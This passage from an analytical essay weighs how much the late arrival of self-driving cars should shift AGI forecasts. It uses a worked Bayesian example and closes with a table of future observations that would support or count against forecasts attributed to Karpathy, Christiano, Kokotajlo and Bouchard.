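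Karpathy described a case in which more money would not have helped. In OpenAI's early years he worked on an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. The agent learned by trying actions at random and almost never succeeded, so it got too little feedback to improve. A bigger budget would have paid for more random attempts. He now thinks the team shouldn't have been working on the problem at all, because the agent first needed a language model that could understand what was on the page. Computer-using agents became possible only after other researchers had built large language models.

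Today's models may need something similar. Karpathy tried to identify it in his October list of missing abilities, but agents then improved greatly without at least one of them. This is some evidence that AI research is more limited by inputs than he thought, though it comes from coding, where automatic tests make progress easiest.

### How much one case can show

A simple calculation illustrates Christiano's claim that a lost bet should move a forecaster only slightly. Suppose she gives equal weight to two rules for forecasting new technology. The chance of success within seven years is 60% under the optimistic rule and 20% under the sceptical one, so her own forecast is 40%. If driverless taxis then miss the date, she should trust the sceptical rule twice as much as the optimistic one, because the miss had an 80% chance under the sceptical rule and a 40% chance under the optimistic one.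 Her next forecast falls from 40% to 33%.

Three independent misses would take it down to about 24%. But the failures of Uber, Argo AI and Cruise weren't independent, because the companies worked on the same problem in the same years and all had to deal with rare situations on the road. Fusion and quantum computing are more independent of driving, but they depend on physical machines that are slow to build and improve, so they are less like language models.

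Self-driving is also a biased example, since forecasters use it because it was famously late. Someone looking for the opposite lesson could pick coding agents, which Karpathy had dismissed two months before they started writing most of his code. Christiano reported in 2023 that his own AI predictions over seven years had been wrong in both directions at similar rates. A fair sample would include forecasts that came true early, which people rarely write about.

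The history of self-driving cars shows what can go wrong between a demo and a product, which is a good reason to ask how often an AI system fails and who catches the failures. It is a much weaker reason to add any particular number of years to an AGI forecast.

### What would change the forecasts

Over the next few years, some observations would favour one forecast over another:

| Forecast | Would support it | Would count against it |
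|---|---|---|
| AGI is further off than it looks (Bouchard, and Karpathy in 2025) | In 2029 companies still pay people to check most of what agents do | Agents handle payments and customer databases without review, and insurers cover the losses cheaply |
| Driving justifies only a small shift (Christiano) | Some kinds of work automate earlier than forecast and others later | Nearly every date for unsupervised AI slips by years |
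| Language models escape what held cars back (Kokotajlo) | AI does most AI research unaided before robotaxis reach a million rides a day | Computing power keeps growing, but agents still need supervision |
| Late arrival, then fast growth | Waymo's rides start doubling every six or seven months again | Waymo stays below a million rides a week through 2027 |

The use of agents without review is probably the most informative of these, because Christiano and Karpathy disagree about how much reliability such work needs. But a company's decision to stop checking is not enough evidence by itself and matters less than the loss rate that follows, since Uber had also cut the staff in its test cars before the fatal crash.
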